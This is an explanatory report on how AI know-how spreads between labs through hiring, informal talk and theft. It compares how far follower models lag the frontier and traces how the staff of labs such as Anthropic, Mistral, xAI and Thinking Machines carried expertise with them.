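# How AI know-how spreads through staff moves, leaks and industrial espionage

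## What AI know-how is and how followers can obtain it

AI know-how is the practical knowledge, written or unwritten, needed to build a capable AI model. A few companies hold most of it. A frontier lab, or leader, is a developer whose models are among the most capable at a given time; in late 2026 these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A follower is a developer whose best model matches what a leader had some months earlier. Followers include the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), and some Western firms, such as Mistral AI in France and Amazon in the United States. All of them learn from the leaders to some degree. People disagree about how much they learn from publications and products, and how much from people who know the leaders' secrets.

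### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer trains the model by adjusting these numbers until it predicts text well and can carry out tasks. The first ingredient is data, and developers collect far more text, code and images than they use. Much of the skill is in filtering this data and choosing the mix. Later stages of training need different data, such as worked examples and practice problems whose answers a computer can check.

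The training method covers the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights and the order of the stages. Pre-training, on the large general collection of data, comes first. Post-training then shapes the result with examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. Post-training alone can improve a model substantially. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the October 2026 model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the new version narrowed the gap between the best open and the best closed model from 12 points to 3 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

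Chips supply compute, the calculation used to train, test or run models. Most labs use Nvidia's processors; Google also has its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A lab can buy or rent chips, but it has to write or learn the software that makes thousands of them work together on one model. That software splits the model into pieces, moves intermediate results between machines, saves progress, and restarts the run when a chip breaks. If it does this poorly, expensive chips sit idle for much of the day.

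*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers each year on what they disclose, found companies most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Not every company became less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares the six companies present in all three editions, and shows that Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to first and second. Still, companies disclose the least about what rivals would most like to know. Followers have the most to gain from algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished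 methods that give more capability for the same compute.

### Four kinds of know-how

One kind of know-how is documents and code, such as training programs, data recipes, chip designs, settings files and internal memos. A person can copy them in minutes, and the copy is as good as the original. But the files are made to suit the organization that produced them. Code for Google's TPUs and internal tools will not run on a rival's Nvidia machines without a rewrite, and it goes out of date as the lab that wrote it develops newer versions.

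Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but have not written down. For example, an experienced engineer can tell from the curve of a training run that it is going wrong, or judge how well a small experiment predicts the results of a large one. People learn such skills mainly by working together, so the skills spread when staff change employers.

Knowledge of what failed is less obvious and may be worth a great deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Labs seldom publish failed experiments, so a new colleague who remembers them can save an employer some of that spending in one conversation. Epoch AI takes this spending as a sign that knowledge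 spillovers (benefits one organisation gets from another's research without paying for it) have not spared followers the cost of experimenting. That seems right, though nobody knows how much more followers would have spent without spillovers.

The last kind is knowledge of which direction works, which can fit in a sentence. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others work hard to do it too. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, several labs followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for DeepSeek-R1, the best known of these, and about ten times as many for o1, though it labels the o1 figure speculative. Earlier, a small academic team working from limited public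 information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Fast imitation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a leak, since releasing a product shows everyone which direction works.

### The routes open to a follower

| Route | What the follower does | What it mostly carries |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | Runs its own experiments | New methods, including some the leaders lack |
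| Papers | Reads what others publish and rebuilds it | Directions that work, sometimes with code |
| Open weights | Downloads a finished model, studies it, trains it further | The model's design and abilities, usually without the data |
| Distillation | Trains a model on a stronger model's outputs | Abilities, without the method behind them |
| Hiring | Employs people who have worked at a leader | Tacit skill, memory of failures, a sense of direction |
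| Talk | Hears from insiders who keep their jobs | Directions and failures, in fragments |
| Theft | Takes files without permission | Documents and code |

This report covers hiring, talk and theft, which can overlap. An engineer who takes a folder of source code to a new employer falls under both hiring and theft, and the courts decide whether the folder is a trade secret. Epoch AI thinks that only a follower's own research gives it much chance of overtaking the leaders, while copying mainly helps it catch up. Know-how also flows from followers to leaders, who read the followers' papers and hire some researchers from poorer labs.

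Open weights are a model's learned numbers, published for anyone to download and run. They reveal the network's design and let users train the model further, but the developer can still keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers see only its answers.

Distillation uses those answers. The follower sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. (Epoch AI considers the word inaccurate for this practice, but it remains in common use.) The amount of material needed is not enormous. Around 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. However, the size of the follower's model, called the student, limits how well it can perform. When R1's answers were used to train several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter student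 scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. A lab that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task will probably still have to build its own reinforcement learning, because a strong model's answers do not include the training system behind them.

Claims about which labs have distilled others' models remain accusations. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to 佘, Moonshot says the jump in Kimi K3 came from original work on the underlying design. The column lists a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and new forms of attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another). Nobody can copy an optimiser from a chatbot's replies, so these parts must have come by another route, but the list does not show how much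 of K3's score they account for. 佘 also argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American labs had tightened their defences against distillation, but any replies collected earlier would have remained usable, which weakens this evidence.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, in data through December 2025.

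Open-weight models provide a second comparison, which partly overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at around three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag since January at four months, or 8 index points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

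*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a different index, from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On the same index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

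Government testers mostly find a longer lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

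A fair summary for late 2026 is three to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

### What "months behind" measures

A follower's lag is the time between its model's release and the first day a leader's public model reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model in the table to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5 had already scored 150.0, within that range, in August 2025. An estimate for a single model can therefore easily be wrong by a few months, so averages over many models are more reliable.

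The measured lag also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Raschka finds Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that date the lag was 52 days.

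Then there is the choice of tests. CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam items. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A statistical fit to all the answers then gives every model a single ability score, and every 200 points on the published scale multiply the odds of solving a given task by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, a difference of more than tenfold in the odds. On high-school competition mathematics the two were nearly level, at 97% and 100% on one test. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

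The tests DeepSeek chose put the same model about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. DeepSeek has reasons to choose flattering tests, and CAISI, as a US agency, is not neutral in a race with China, but it did commit to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see, or because the questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. If so, public tests most understate the gap for the followers that rely most on distillation.

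The count leaves out models that leaders hold back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, described the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. This matters more for know-how than for products, because an employee who leaves knows what the lab uses internally, which may be well ahead of anything on sale.

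But even a follower that understood a leader's method on the day of release would need three months for a new training run, on Epoch AI's rough assumption. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in less time than that. Post-training an existing model is quicker than training a new one, but Moonshot must still have had most of what it needed before Fable 5.1 came out.

A follower that stays seven months behind is improving as fast as the leaders, and according to Epoch AI, many followers do so with roughly a tenth of the compute. The length of the lag doesn't show how they keep up, because hiring, distillation and good original research would all produce the same number. Being close to the people who have the know-how evidently doesn't guarantee a shorter lag. Amazon recruits in the same country as the leading labs, yet its best open model was nearly twice as far behind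 as Moonshot's. One pair of models proves little, though, and Amazon may have been aiming at something other than the top score.

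## What a researcher carries from one lab to another

### One move, step by step

Yi Tay spent most of his career training language models at Google, then left to help start Reka, which builds its own. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024), he describes what he could still use after the move and what he had to replace.

He had to replace the machines he had used at Google. There he had worked only with TPUs, and he could hardly recall one failing, even in long runs. Reka rented clusters of hundreds or thousands of Nvidia chips from several suppliers. Some clusters broke down every few hours, and others had storage so slow that attempts to save the model's progress timed out.

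Tay had to replace the software too. The Google training programs he liked best had little support outside the company, and colleagues who had never worked there found them hard to use. Reka chose PyTorch, a popular public toolkit, and Tay spent his first months struggling with tools that most programmers outside Google take for granted. The team wrote its own programs for monitoring training runs and saving progress, and installed its own file system.

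Tay kept his judgement. A big company can scale up in stages, say from 1 billion parameters to 8, 64 and 300 billion, testing many settings at each stage and keeping the best. Reka had too little compute for that, so it arrived at its 7-billion and 21-billion-parameter models after very few short trial runs, changing many settings at once and relying on instinct. Tay credits the "strong prior", or good sense of what was worth trying, that he and several colleagues had built up in earlier jobs. In less than a year Reka matched GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which were by then a step below the best models.

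Tay is explaining his own success, and nobody ran the same project with a team that lacked the experience. Still, his frankness about how much he had to rebuild makes his account more believable. He has since returned to Google DeepMind, presumably with what he learned at Reka.

The legal line falls in roughly the same place. California courts generally do not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a rival for a set time. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that leavers there cannot violate intellectual property but can take the knowledge they gained at work. They can safely use their instinct about sensible settings, but not a folder of code. It is harder to judge cases in between, such as an exact, unpublished setting that someone remembers. This may still be a trade secret,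 meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Disputes can also begin before anyone is hired. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple is suing OpenAI and alleges that it used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

### What a remembered recipe saves

A training recipe is the full set of choices for one stage of training. Labs rarely publish the search that led to a recipe, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so for reinforcement learning. Working mostly at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on finding out which choices matter. They described each method by a curve:

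*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share of test problems the model solves after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The curve shows why the search takes so much compute. Suppose two imaginary methods both start at 0.20, with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours; the other has a ceiling of 0.61 but needs 3,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the method with the lower ceiling leads by 0.46 to 0.43. It loses the lead at about 6,100 hours, and by 16,000 it trails by 0.50 to 0.55. A lab that only compared scores at 4,000 hours would therefore pick the wrong method for a longer run. Khatri and colleagues' early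 trials were about that long, and they avoided this mistake by fitting curves and extending them. A researcher who already knows which method does better in long runs doesn't need to repeat the trials.

| Search step | What Khatri and colleagues found | What a hire who remembers it can spare a new employer |
|---|---|---|
| How to run answering and training side by side | Two schemes reach similar ceilings, but one gets there much faster | Trials of the slower scheme |
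| The loss function, which turns rewards into changes to the weights | Two newer formulas beat a popular one by a wide margin | Long runs with the popular one |
| Precision of the arithmetic in the model's last layer | Higher precision raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 | Hunting for a fault that looks like a weak method |
| How to rescale the rewards | Three variants perform about equally | Nearly the whole comparison |
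| Attempts per problem, from 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed | Almost no difference | Nearly the whole comparison |
| Whether the chosen parts work together | They do, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each | Some of these runs |

The precision fix is the sort of thing a new colleague might mention over lunch. In reinforcement learning one program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. The two round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The training formula divides one probability by the other, and small errors there can spoil the learning. Someone who does not know this sees a disappointing result and has little reason to suspect rounding. The remedy fits in a sentence. (MiniMax had found it and published it, so in this case nobody needed to change jobs.)

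But the tip is less useful without its context. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from their finished recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, but a larger model of a different design did worse. The fix made a big difference with older loss functions. A new employer whose setup differs therefore has to retest the tip, even if the hire remembers it correctly. The team's longest single run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A hire who remembered the whole recipe could let a new employer start a run of that size after a few checks and skip most of the search.

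Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a similar account of pre-training. The company, which hosts and builds open models, trained a small model called SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. More than 100 trial runs, plus debugging, took another 161,280. About 115,000 of those hours went on planned trials, and a person with a proven recipe could have saved many of them. The other 46,000 went on an unexpected fault that forced the team to restart after 1 trillion tokens. A recipe would not have prevented the fault, because it was in Hugging Face's own setup, but an engineer who had seen something similar might have found it sooner.

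Research papers seldom report what went wrong. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Hugging Face researcher Tunstall complains that published reports make every decision look obvious in hindsight and omit most of the decisions that mattered. One failure Hugging Face does share is that training small models on scientific papers from the arXiv repository can make them worse, even though the papers sound like ideal training text. A developer who knows this can skip an experiment that would otherwise seem worth running.

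Knowledge of what failed may also transfer better than knowledge of what worked. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps a small model needs a longer test. But in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, larger batches of problems did worse at first and better in the end, so a short test could have wrongly ruled them out. A list of failed experiments is therefore most useful when the person who brings it also remembers how long each one ran.

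Hires who remembered everything from their last lab could save a company, at most, the research compute it spends on anything other than the final training runs behind its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Zhipu AI's in periods of about a year ending in 2025. The upper limit on the saving is therefore 77% to 90%, but this is a loose limit because it includes spending on making training data and on training models that were never released. If followers already learned most of what they needed from leaders, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that prediction and Zhipu AI barely does. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it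 covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

### What the new employer must already have

A researcher's know-how is useful only to a lab that has the means to apply it. Fanelli told Schneider and Hauser that a lab needs experts in algorithms, systems engineering and hardware, and that even someone at OpenAI with a unique idea might lack the rest of the equipment to use it. Data matters as much, because remembering a training mixture of code, mathematics and web text helps only an employer that has comparable collections. Hugging Face considers data curation by far the biggest influence on a model's quality, apart from how often the team trains.

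Compute sets a harder limit on how much of a researcher's know-how a new employer can use. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million. MiniMax spent $141 million and Zhipu AI $216 million on all research compute over the periods that Denain and Wu examined, so their combined spending would not have covered those runs. According to Epoch AI, some innovations, including the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. A researcher from a rich lab may therefore bring methods that help only at a scale the new employer cannot reach.

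A lab that already has the people and machines may need very little information to reproduce another lab's method. Epoch AI repeats a rumour, which it finds believable, that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing it.

The academic imitation of AlphaFold 2 is better documented and gives some idea of what outsiders miss. The academic team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training methods. Its program scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off published charts. A former member of the AlphaFold team could have supplied those details. The missing details may not explain the whole gap, because the academics probably also used about half as much compute.

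### Why one hire rarely knows the whole system

People specialise, and labs reinforce this by compartmentalising, giving staff only the information their own project requires. OpenAI calls its version "tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the barriers between teams cover code, data and conversations, and applied to the o1 model. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the policy. Under rules like these, someone who designed practice problems for reinforcement learning may never have seen the pre-training data mix. A lab that hires this person learns one part of the system in detail and, at best, an outline of the parts it connects to.

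A lab learns more by hiring several people from the same competitor than by hiring one. They can correct one another's memories, and they already know how to divide the work. The group need not be large. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3, with a few more for each added specialty, such as post-training or images. A current frontier model would surely take more people, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and Meta published a good deal about it.

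A senior researcher can also bring a team indirectly, by attracting other scientists. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after people offer this ability along with judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Some companies instead take on a startup's team all at once, as Nvidia did in 2026 with the team behind Essential AI.

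Some of what makes a lab productive probably stays behind when a researcher leaves. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that work together for long periods. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* that ideas move between labs fairly freely and that the bottleneck is human effort and organisational culture. If he is right, a lab trying to catch up can hire people who know exactly what to do and still make slow progress.

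### Inside access as 2.5 months of foresight

In May 2026 the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an attempt to estimate the value of inside knowledge. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, compares two hypothetical offers. One is a crystal ball that tells Buck everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. The other is a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that an employee normally gets. Buck says he would value the two equally if *n* were 2.5.

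This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and it is close to the median view of the lab employees he asked informally. He says he is not very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey.

Buck and Anders rank three areas of knowledge, without giving a separate figure for each. Safety work comes first, because employees know much more than outsiders about how their lab trains models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how far they can trust their colleagues to respond sensibly. Knowledge of unreleased models' capabilities comes second. It used to be worth more. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes labs to release models sooner. Algorithms and network design come last, though there were exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" results on how to balance a model's size against its training data, which people at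 OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published them. Allowing for compartmentalisation, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

The estimate is of what information is worth to someone trying to make AI safe, and the figure for someone building a rival model could be quite different. A rival would care most about the algorithms, which Buck puts last, and very little about which managers are trustworthy. Buck also starts from an unusually good position, since he talks to lab researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like important leaks. A follower with fewer such contacts would gain more. But a crystal ball only has to inform its owner, while a follower must still turn the information into a trained model. For these reasons, 2.5 months is a poor guide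 to how much hiring shortens a follower's lag, although it suggests that insiders at one lab are not years ahead of informed outsiders.

Buck and Anders expect the advantage to shrink for a while as labs release models faster. It could then grow sharply if one lab's AI systems sped up its research and the lab kept its best models to itself. Faster progress would also make ten weeks of foresight more valuable.

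### How quickly know-how ages

Employees get early knowledge of a lab's work for as long as they work there. When they leave, their inside knowledge stops growing, and some parts of it go out of date sooner than others.

Knowledge of what a lab is about to release goes out of date first, usually on the day of the release. Training recipes stay current somewhat longer. In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning recipe with four others from papers published that year. Three came from the developers of DeepSeek, Magistral and MiniMax-M1, and the fourth was a widely used method called DAPO. The new recipe had a higher performance ceiling than any of the four. If a researcher had left a lab that spring with the best published recipe, it would have been out of date by autumn, at least on the mathematics problems used in the study. Finished models also go out of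 date. Fanelli observed in 2024 that anyone who stole GPT-4's weights would get a model trained two years earlier, and would then have to work out how to run it.

General skill lasts for years. The transformer dates from 2017, and Hugging Face finds its basic structure has changed little since. Tay's sense of which settings to try remained useful after a change of chips, software and employer.

The faster a new employer can work, therefore, the more of a hire's knowledge is still current when it reaches a product. An established lab that already has a training system might use a tip in its next run, while Reka needed most of a year to build a system and train competitive models on it. A lab that relied on hiring alone to get the leaders' current recipes would have to keep hiring people who had recently left them, since each person's knowledge of the details would be much less useful within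 a year.

### Whether the leaders have lasting secrets

Some well-informed people think that researchers who change labs now bring little that the new lab doesn't already know. Sebastian Raschka, whose measurements of the open-weight lag appear above, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2026 that he did not expect any company to have technology that no other company had, because researchers change labs so often. He thought the differences between companies would come from budgets and hardware. Buck and Anders also doubt that labs have much "secret sauce". They point out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though the developers of open-weight models have less compute and worse data.

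A footnote in their own post weakens that argument. Developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training on a leading model's answers, so the gap in test scores understates how far behind their algorithms are. If a follower matched a leader's earlier model with a tenth of the compute through better methods alone, those methods would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader's were. They would need to be only twice as efficient if distillation had already cut the compute fivefold. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. A follower could therefore score close to the leader while lacking several of its methods, and would still have good reason to hire the people who know them.

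Many followers publish their methods, so there is evidence about those methods besides test scores. When Khatri and colleagues assembled their recipe from the best parts they could find, they took the loss function and the precision fix from MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. So at least some of MiniMax's methods were good enough for researchers at a much richer company to adopt. The comparison could not include the unpublished recipes of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are the ones a follower would most like to hire someone to explain.

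## Staff who leave to found or join rival labs

Some companies started with people who knew a leading lab's unpublished methods because they had helped develop them. Anthropic is the best-known example, and it has since become a leading lab itself. In the table, a model counts as near the frontier if its developer's own comparison or an independent ranking placed it among the five or so strongest models available at the time. This test is lenient, and Mistral passes it only in its own comparison.

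| Lab | Founders' former employers | Founded | Money raised | Months to a model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | $704 million by April 2022 | 26 (Claude, March 2023) |
| Mistral AI | Google DeepMind and Meta, both in Paris | April 2023 | About €490 million by December 2023 | 10 (Mistral Large, February 2024) |
| xAI | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others | March 2023 | More than $6 billion by May 2024 | 17 (Grok-2, August 2024) |
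| Safe Superintelligence | Mainly OpenAI | June 2024 | About $3 billion by April 2025 | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | February 2025 | $2 billion by July 2025 | None (first model after 17 months) |

The quickest of the five labs had the least money, which suggests that funding wasn't the only factor. But the labs that started later also had more published work to build on.

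### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. Several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left too, and by early 2021 they had founded Anthropic. Between them they had seen most parts of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Tom Brown and Ben Mann were the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, which gave OpenAI reason to build such a large model. Amodei had also co-written early papers on training models from human preferences, a method developers later used to turn raw language models into assistants.

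The scaling law for compute is short enough to remember:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. *C* is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size for it, and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A developer could use this formula to estimate how much a larger run would reduce the loss before paying for the run.

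All of this was public. Kaplan and his co-authors had published the scaling law in January 2020. The GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the share of training text from each source. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the filtered text. Beyond what was in the papers, the founders' advantage was probably practical knowledge of how to keep a training run of that size going and which experiments had failed.

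That extra knowledge does not seem to have been decisive, because Anthropic did not reproduce GPT-3 faster than people who had only the papers. The South Korean company Naver announced a 204-billion-parameter model in May 2021. In August the Israeli company AI21 Labs released one with 178 billion parameters that did about as well as GPT-3. Anthropic first described a model of its own, with 52 billion parameters, in December. The comparison is a little unfair, since Naver and AI21 already existed when the GPT-3 paper came out and Anthropic had to start from nothing. Still, several groups reproduced GPT-3 in about a year without hiring anyone who wrote the paper.

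Anthropic did better at the next step, making a model useful in conversation. It says it had finished training the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, about 18 months after the company's founding and some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held Claude back until 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly stronger. Anthropic did not pass GPT-4 on most of the standard tests until it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

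By then the founders' inside knowledge of OpenAI was more than three years old, and they had left before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Anthropic's later success must therefore owe more to its own research, later hires and money than to what the founders knew about OpenAI. Anthropic had already raised $704 million by April 2022, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, shared the Amodeis' concern about AI safety. An equally skilled team without a reputation for that concern might not have got FTX's money.

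### Mistral and the traffic between American and European labs

Mistral's founders started the company in Paris, where they had already been working for other AI labs. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind's office there, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's. Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla paper. Lample and Lacroix had co-written the paper on Meta's first Llama models, which were fairly small but trained on unusually large amounts of text.

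Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out five months after they founded the company. It beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model nearly twice its size, on every test Mistral reported. The network followed Llama's published design, with changes to the attention mechanism that other researchers had already published. Mistral did not disclose what text it trained the model on. If the founders' experience gave them an edge, it was probably in choosing and cleaning that text, which is also the part outsiders would find hardest to copy.

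Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024 and ranked it second to GPT-4 among models that any developer could pay to use. But GPT-4 was nearly a year old by then, and Mistral has since fallen behind the leading labs.

Researchers also move in the other direction. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind in Zurich at the end of 2024 to open an OpenAI office there. About half a year later they joined Meta, as Beyer confirmed on X. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company, which he based in Paris. Since American companies run large research offices in Paris, London and Zurich, a European start-up can recruit from a leading AI company without asking anyone to emigrate.

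### xAI, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk started xAI with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. His reputation also allowed him to raise billions of dollars. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a building in Memphis, creating one of the largest clusters in the world at the time. That August it released Grok-2, which brought it close to the frontier. Because xAI acquired its talent and compute so close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its progress.

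Thinking Machines is more informative, because it had famous founders and plenty of money and still fell well short. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it with other OpenAI veterans, including John Schulman, who had led much of the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*, investors valued the company at $12 billion by July 2025. Its first model for broad use, Inkling, came a year later (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

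Thinking Machines, whose team had helped to run OpenAI's research, raised $2 billion. Its model Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points above the previous best American open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). The same month, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2, from the follower lab Z.ai, at 51. Inkling was ten points behind GLM-5.2, although about a year of Z.ai's research compute had cost around a ninth of what Thinking Machines had raised. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since money raised is not money spent and Z.ai is several years older.

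Part of the explanation may be that the lab had a different aim. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents the model as one that customers can adapt for themselves, and the lab sells a service for doing so. As The Decoder noted, the announcement says that Inkling is not the strongest model available. The lab trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens and produced some of the data with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, so a company with many former OpenAI staff was learning from a Chinese follower. The second generation was better. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 on a revised, harder version of the index, which it says is far above the lab's earlier models.

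Thinking Machines also had trouble keeping the people who had attracted its funding. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng announced in July that she was leaving, the fourth co-founder to go within a year by Axios' count. She said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build better ones, which her announcement did not mention.

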